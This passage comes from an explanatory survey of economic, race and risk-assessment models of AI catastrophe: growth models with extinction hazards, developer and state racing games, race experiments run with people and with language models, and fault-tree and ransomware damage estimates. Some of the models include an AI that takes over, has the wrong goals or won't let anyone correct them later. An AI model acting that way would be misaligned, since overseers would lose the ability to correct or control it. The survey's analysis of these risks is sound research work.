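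The framework can represent the first two of AI Frontiers' disagreements well, but its structure mostly determines the answer to the third. AI speeds up research in the model, but physical tasks still hold research back, and the effect on labour productivity is well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce explosive growth whatever inputs the user chooses. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the productivity effect is probably too low. Someone who expects explosive growth therefore disagrees with the model's structure and can't express that view by changing its parameters.

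Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, in which AI progress could become ten times as fast in about 17 months. The two results are compatible because this one concerns the quality of AI software after AI has taken over all AI research, while the other concerns output in an economy where much of the work is still physical. AI progress could therefore be very rapid while economic growth by 2030 is modest.

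None of these growth models includes a catastrophe. They estimate how fast AI or the economy would change, and Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among the things they leave out. Chan and colleagues warn that an explosion would leave less time to deal with dangers and could cause people to lose control of AI. But their equation has no term for either, so its result of 17 months would be the same whether the resulting systems were harmless or deadly. To get a probability of catastrophe from a growth model, someone has to add a hazard rate, as a few economists have done for extinction.

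## Growth models that include a chance of extinction

Economists who include a chance of AI catastrophe in growth models ask how much danger is worth accepting for faster growth. They either assume a probability of catastrophe or solve for the highest probability worth accepting, and they don't estimate the hazard rate. The catastrophe is nearly always human extinction.

### When to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which appeared in a journal the following year, the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow at a rate of g a year but carries an extinction hazard of δ a year. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. If people survive, they keep the consumption they have reached for ever. With today's consumption set to 1,

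expected welfare = exp(−δT) × u(c), where c = exp(gT).

The first factor is the probability of survival. The second, u(c), is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from consuming c, and death has a utility of zero.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g. This is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c). Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

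u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio starts at about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under log utility, the curvature is 1 and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing.

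| | Log utility | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, u(c) | 6 + ln c | 7 − 1/c |
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 + ln c | 7c − 1 |
| Consumption when this value reaches 10 | 54.6 | 1.57 |
| Years of 10% growth needed | 40 | 4.5 |
| Cumulative hazard | 0.40 | 0.045 |
| Chance of extinction | 33% | 4.4% |

These results match the ones in Jones's paper. With log utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking to become 55 times richer. With a curvature of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. The same reasoning implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, who have more to lose and less to gain.

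Jones calls his hazard rates "completely made up". If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below today's value of 6, so society should never start. Under log utility, the best choice changes from 40 years to none as the hazard rises from 1% to 1.67% a year, and nobody can measure the hazard that precisely.

### Longer lives

A second version of the model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment of adoption. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and Jones solves for the highest risk worth taking. With a curvature of 2, that risk is 4.9%, and it would rise only to 7.1% if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once.

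If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life are not limited by the ceiling on utility, which extra consumption soon reaches. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change life expectancy.

Giving more weight to future generations normally lowers the acceptable risk of extinction, but longer lives reverse this effect. When Jones reduces the discount rate to nearly zero in the case of infinite wealth and longer lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. This is partly because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

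All these figures rest on the assumption that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people would disagree. If extinction is worse, because it would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do, the acceptable risks are lower.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

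The best amount to spend depends on how much the spending lowers the risk. Jones's central case assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Half of this risk is preventable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best share ranges from 5.9% to 29.5%. The highest figure comes from counting the welfare of one future generation, whereas the others count only people alive today.

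Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and nearly always zero in the rest. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the central case buys about $3 worth of safety. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same dollar would buy about 30 cents' worth, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

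Evidence is therefore most needed on how much safety spending reduces the risk. Jones has no data on this and tries a wide range of values. His comparison with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a 0.3% mortality risk, shows that such large sums are possible, but not that spending them on AI safety would work.

### Both models in one notation

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the 2025 paper at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research. The slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023), carry a date two years too early. They write both of Jones's models as one problem, in which society chooses an action, a, to maximise

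P(a) × (value if catastrophe happens) + (1 − P(a)) × (value if it does not).

| | Running AI | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Action, a | Years of use, T | Spending, x |
| Probability of catastrophe, P(a) | 1 − exp(−δT), which rises with T | δ(x), which falls as x rises |
| Value if catastrophe happens | 0 | Utility from this period's consumption |
| Value if it does not | Utility from higher consumption for ever | Utility from this period's consumption, plus the value of the future |

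In both columns, the modeller has to supply P(a). Lashkari doubts that the two actions are separate, because most proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development. The slides also raise the possibility that people dislike not knowing the probability and would rather plan for the worst plausible one. In Jones's first model, someone who thought δ could be either 1% or 2% would then plan for 2% and never start.

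Lashkari's most awkward point for Jones is that studies of how the value people place on their lives rises with income imply a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8, below even that of log utility. In Jones's first example, the value of a year of life would then fall as people got richer and never reach 10, so society should run the AI for ever, although extinction would eventually be almost certain. This is hard to accept as advice. More likely, people's choices about small risks at ordinary incomes are a poor guide to whether to risk the whole species to become 55 times richer.

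### A tolerable risk of one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They assume that AI can bring explosive growth only if it takes over, since human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. Their probability of doom, which covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, is

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

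Growiec and Prettner break extinction risk from AI into four probabilities. AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁, takes over with probability p₂ and has the wrong goals with probability p₃. If its goals are right at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it won't let anyone correct them later. Growiec and Prettner don't assign values to these probabilities. They calculate how much risk would be tolerable if a takeover raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With log utility, society should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With a utility curvature of 2, which they consider more realistic, it should accept a chance of only about one in 100,000.

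Jones's figure for the same curvature is 4.9%, thousands of times higher. The gap comes mainly from how the models value a year of life and has little to do with AI. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply a starting value of about 47,000. At a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion at Jones's $40,000 a year. The 47,000 looks like an annual income in dollars, which would put the minimum needed to survive at one dollar a year. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's model, their equations give a tolerable risk of about 8%.

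Their case for spending more on safety is less sensitive to this choice. Even with log utility, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But that figure assumes the risk would be removed completely, and no one currently has a way to do that.

### If standing still is dangerous

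In the models so far, a society that does without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops this assumption. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people exposed to it indefinitely.

Their argument depends on the difference between state risk, which comes from spending time at a given level of technology, and step risk (they call it transition risk), which comes from each advance. Suppose society faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year for the 100 years it needs to develop good defences. The total chance of catastrophe is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to about 5%.

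With step risk, by contrast, if progress requires 100 experiments that each have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation, the total risk is about 10% at any speed. But hurrying might make each experiment more dangerous. If doubling the speed doubles the risk of each one, the total rises to about 18%. In a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase step risk in this way. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

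Growth can also reduce risk by making people richer. A rich society loses less by giving up some consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and later fall, a pattern called an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The Marginal Revolution post *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reprints the abstract of the paper's latest version, which concludes that the safest growth rate "may easily be high".

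The curve requires governments to act on people's growing willingness to pay for safety. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad also objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from new technology. If so, consuming less doesn't necessarily make a society safer. The 2024 result applies to an acceleration that affects all sectors equally, but an intelligence explosion might speed up AI long before it speeds up the defences against it.

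### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Society can adopt it one sector at a time and learns about the danger as time passes. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 8%, and after twenty years to 3%.

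It is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up only once people are fairly sure it is safe. This conclusion depends on adoption being hard to reverse. If a school system could drop AI tutors as soon as they proved harmful, it would have less reason to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a more productive technology does more damage if it goes wrong. According to the abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster growth "paradoxically leads to slower optimal adoption" when the potential damage is large. In Jones's first model, by contrast, faster growth is a reason to run the AI for longer because it doesn't change the hazard. Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A social media platform, for instance, might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy.

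This kind of learning suits dangers that give some warning or that become less likely the longer nothing happens. It is less useful if the danger appears only when AI passes a new level of capability, because years of safety with weaker systems would then be poor evidence that stronger ones are safe.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately increases their life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below

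1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the figure would be 33%. The conclusion depends mostly on the 1,400 years and on leaving out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait, but about 2.5% of them die each year from other causes. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If the risk is already 5%, there is no reason to wait.

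Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lowers the 97% threshold to about 44%. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives "launch asap" without discounting and "never" with it.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. The best plan in that version is often to develop AI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. The reply was that the paper examines one moral perspective, which need not be the right one overall.

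### The same risk, opposite decisions

Three of these models can answer the same question: how large an immediate risk of extinction would advanced AI be worth?

| Model | Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | Curvature of 2; a year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption | 0.001% |
| Jones | Curvature of 2; lives get no longer | 4.9% |
| Growiec and Prettner, recalculated | Curvature of 2; a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | 8% |
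| Jones | Curvature of 2; life expectancy doubles | 29% |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years; 3% discounting | 44% |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years; no discounting | 97% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should refuse to launch under the assumptions in the first three rows and launch under those in the last three. Two people who agree on the risk could therefore want opposite policies because they make different assumptions. If they share the same assumptions, one who puts the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 25% should choose the same policy, since no threshold in the table falls between those figures.

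The 10% has to come from outside the model. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, but uses 1% to be conservative.

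## Models of competition between AI developers

In Jones's models, society as a whole decides how much risk to take. In practice, several companies and at least two governments decide separately, and each may fear that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Researchers use race models to study whether competition makes developers careless even when they would all rather be careful.

### Trading safety for speed

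*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and a careless team can beat a more capable one. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

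A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows how capable either team is, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each then has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team raised its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would fall by about 0.01, and its expected payoff would fall to about 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.2499.

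Suppose each team knows both teams' capabilities, and one team's capability is 0.2 higher. The trailing team can cut its safety to zero, so the leader stays ahead only if it keeps its own safety at or just below 0.2.

| What the teams know | Leader's advantage | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | Any | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both capabilities | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both capabilities | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
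| Both capabilities | Average over all cases | 0.33 | 67% |

Knowledge makes a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous. Close races are more common in this example, so knowledge raises the average danger.

According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In the example, a third team would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% even if no team knew its own or its rivals' capabilities. Less enmity reduces the danger because the team that is behind has less reason to take risks. If each team valued a rival's safe win half as much as its own, a team leading by 0.2 could double its safety to 0.4.

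These percentages follow from the assumed spread of capabilities, not from data about AI. The teams also choose only once, so none can slow down in return for a rival doing the same.

### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them.

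Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm's AI is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms ignore any harm to the rest of society. Until a disaster occurs, a firm's own progress increases its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress reduces them at a lower rate β.

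For example, suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30%, safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is above the threshold. The model then has two cutoffs, (1 − g) × (α − β) = 5% and (1 − g) × α = 20%.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What is stable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| 5% to 20% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone |
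| Above 20% | Pacing | A leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival races |

The growth rates are invented, but they illustrate how dangerous a race can be without either firm having reason to leave it. At a hazard of 15% a year, ten years of racing would bring a 78% chance of disaster, yet neither firm would gain by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples from the middle region, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns only 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. Firms in this region could move from racing to pacing if each came to expect restraint from the other, even if the danger and the profits stayed the same.

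Faster safety research also favours pacing. If safety research moved at three-quarters of the maximum speed, the cutoffs in the example would halve, because firms would gain less by moving faster than it. But if AI is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even where pacing would otherwise be stable, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, which nobody can measure today.

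Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose firms see a rival's new model only when it is deployed, some time after it was built. During this delay, a firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race unnoticed and build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then races too. In the example, if firms discount future profits at 20% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which firms will still hold back as about 28 months when the hazard is 10% a year, but only about five months when it is 6%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

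### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies go through the takeoff period, and each decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. One company wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning. A catastrophe at any company, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, destroys what all three stand to gain.

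Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a company because it prefers earlier income, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. But the company counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, all the hazard counts, and the prize can be ignored because some company will win it anyway. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

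| | Research share of computing power | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Companies count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on which of the two causes we remove first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it once companies already count all the hazard they add closes only 39%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard is more willing to take risks for the prize. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

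Gan takes the 75% input and the 18 months from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier* (August 2026), where the 75% is a judgement. If the input is 25% instead, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, and the contest's average share falls to 44%.

Gan also chose the value of a head start so that racing companies would spend exactly half their computing power on research, so the model is not evidence that companies will race this fast. If that value were half as large, the takeoff period would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as large, the figures would be 15 months and 81%.

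Under some assumptions, no value of a head start makes 50% a stable choice. This happens if

- the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%
- a year's pause for safety research would leave that chance above about 49%, instead of the 40% that Gan assumes
- more than about 79% of the hazard is state risk rather than step risk.

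The 13-month limit is a problem because it falls within the range of median forecasts that Gan cites for this period, which run from 9 to 18 months. But companies would not necessarily slow down in these cases. With a 12-month takeoff period and the original value of a head start, they spend 95% of their computing power on research, the most the model allows. Below the 11.8% limit, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to make them spend more than 50% on research, even without a contest.

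A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, which governments may not be willing to impose. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best such rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. If one company cut its research share to 0.06% on its own, its rivals would cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, if racing companies raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on research, it would fall to about 4%.

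### Would a shared catastrophe deter states?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe would not stop two states from racing to AGI. Suppose an AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

first to deploy: 0.8 × V − 200 − 10
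second: −200

where V is the value of a safe AGI. The expected loss of 200 from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever V is above 12.5, but it is worth more than nothing only when V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one alone, so the region gets wider.

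The cancellation requires that a state's rival will deploy AGI anyway, and no more safely than the state would. If V is 100, going first is worth −130 and going second −200, but both states would get zero if neither deployed. Tan accepts that cooperation may be possible before a race begins, and applies the model to a race already under way. The argument is most convincing when each side believes that the other is about to deploy. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, though in this example the loser would have to receive almost half.

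In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a state's choice does affect the danger. Two states can race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if it paused, there is none. The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured against the benefit of winning safely. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where small advantages usually decide the outcome, the formulas give these results:

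| Cost of catastrophe, C | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

This is the same pattern as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is also possible, in which it pauses while the other races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues conclude that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. But a state that pauses in their model can still win, only more slowly, so pausing looks more like careful development than a ban. They support their claim that C is rising largely with opinion polls, open letters and summits, which are weak evidence of how governments would weigh catastrophe against military advantage.

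A moratorium could also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the leading country is six months ahead and that both countries freeze their AI capabilities while their computing power keeps growing. This growth would let a follower that cheats catch up faster later in the pause. It would need 12 months at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. With less time to respond, the leader needs closer monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

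In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause, which would require much more favorable conditions than these. Gan says that the example's values for survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, so the shrinking response time is a more reliable result than any of the dates.

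### When openness helps

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan in both papers, find that openness can make it safer. These results are compatible because the models differ in what information is revealed and how developers can respond.

| Model | What developers learn | How they can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Choose a safety level once |
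| Fudenberg and Koh | Whether a rival has sped up | Speed up too |
| Gan, companies | Their rivals' research findings | Use the findings at once |
| Gan, countries | Whether a rival is secretly advancing | Restart development |

When teams choose only once, a team that learns the race is close has a reason to cut safety, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Openness instead reduces the reward for cheating if firms can keep responding to each other, because a rival will soon notice and speed up. This works only if firms are willing to hold back in the first place. Below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, they race no matter how much they can see.

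Gan's model goes further by having companies share the capability itself. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would bring the danger closer for all of them. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

An audit showing that two companies are almost level could reduce or increase the danger of a race. It would make cheating harder to hide if the companies had agreed to pace themselves, but without an agreement, each would learn that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A regulator could reduce this danger by checking how much computing power each company uses for research without revealing whose models are better. Roussel and colleagues similarly conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would favour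 a moratorium, but they have not yet added this uncertainty to their model.

### Races in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a large prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

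Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that players who were behind tended to take more risks. In the main analyses, the effect of being ahead or behind depended on the player's own last move and was only sometimes statistically significant.

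In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with language models. People chose unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds. The averages for the seven AI models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People used nearly all the strategies, while most of the AI models used a narrow range. GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54%, close to the human figure, but responded differently from people to its opponent's moves.

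Pham and colleagues also checked whether a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the same game came with a different story. Stronger models may well understand the game better, but these results are a reason to test their understanding before treating their choices as strategic.

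Neither study can show how likely a catastrophe is or how much a company would give up to win. The players were individuals or AI systems, not boards or governments, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the games leave out the shared hazard on which Gan's and Tan's results depend. The games are better at testing how sharply behaviour responds to danger. A theoretical version of the game, at its main settings, predicts unsafe development 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. People's behaviour did not change this sharply, which gives reason to doubt that real developers would switch from racing to pacing at a precise cutoff. Experimenters could also test the dispute over openness by adding a shared disaster to the game and randomly choosing which pairs can see each other's progress.

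## Risk assessment methods from nuclear power, cybersecurity and insurance

Race models reduce the danger of AI to a single number, such as a yearly hazard. Safety engineers work in more detail, listing the ways a particular system could fail and calculating how likely those failures are to combine.

### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

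A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if the power supply fails or if both of its pumps fail. If the power supply fails 0.1% of the time and each pump independently fails 1% of the time, the cooling fails about 0.1% + (1% × 1%) = 0.11% of the time. The tree also shows that a third pump would hardly help, since the power supply causes about 90% of the failures.

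An event tree works forwards from a first mishap. Suppose a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling then works or fails, and if it fails, the containment building holds or leaks. If the cooling has a 0.0011 chance of failing and the building leaks in 10% of those cases, the yearly chance of a radiation leak by this route is 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1, or about one in nine million. Engineers can make this estimate without having seen such an accident, because they can test pumps and power supplies separately.

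But a tree in effect gives zero probability to any failure its builders left out. This is tolerable for a reactor, whose parts engineers know well. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that it is a bigger problem for AI. A neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may pursue its objective in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

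### Working without a parts list

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore organise the search for hazards around an AI system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and around the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. For example, they might start with a national blackout and ask what knowledge and access an AI system would need to cause one.

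Assessors then put each scenario's likelihood and severity into broad bands, based on orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it).

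These are conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's chain of premises. If we know each of the three only to within a tenfold range, their product could be anywhere in a thousandfold range, so a precise answer would be misleading. But with broad bands, a safeguard could halve a risk without moving it into a lower band.

### A worked model of ransomware

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, aim for more precise figures by modelling one kind of attack at a time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they calculate

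yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Their most complete example concerns criminals who break into a small company's network, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The table gives their estimates assuming AI doesn't help the criminals.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | Narrowed down from about 700 affiliates of ransomware suppliers |
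| Attempts per group per year | 200 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine steps multiplied together, each with a 50% to 90% chance |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Mostly the cost of recovery, from industry surveys |
| **Yearly damage** | **$102 million** | |

The number of attempts is one of the weaker inputs. The estimate of 350 is based on police and industry records and assumes that a ten-person group succeeds about 35 times a year, but in the finished model a group succeeds only about 13 times. If the records are right, the damage is nearly three times what the model estimates. However, when Murray and colleagues scaled up their ransom figures to all affiliates, they got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that one firm reported for worldwide ransom payments in 2024.

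To add AI to their models, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve particular hacking tasks. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also simulated five experts for all nine models. Based on the best AI results available in October 2025, the simulated experts' answers put expected ransomware damage between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. The human experts predicted much larger increases, some more than ten times as large.

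Expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Narrower ranges leave out the most extreme losses, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference to the attackers. The models leave out how defenders would respond, including by using AI themselves. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

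### Using a network to set a threshold

A regulator may care more about whether a risk has passed a limit than about the average damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to determine this, with phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) as its case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. New evidence about one event can change the probabilities of the others.

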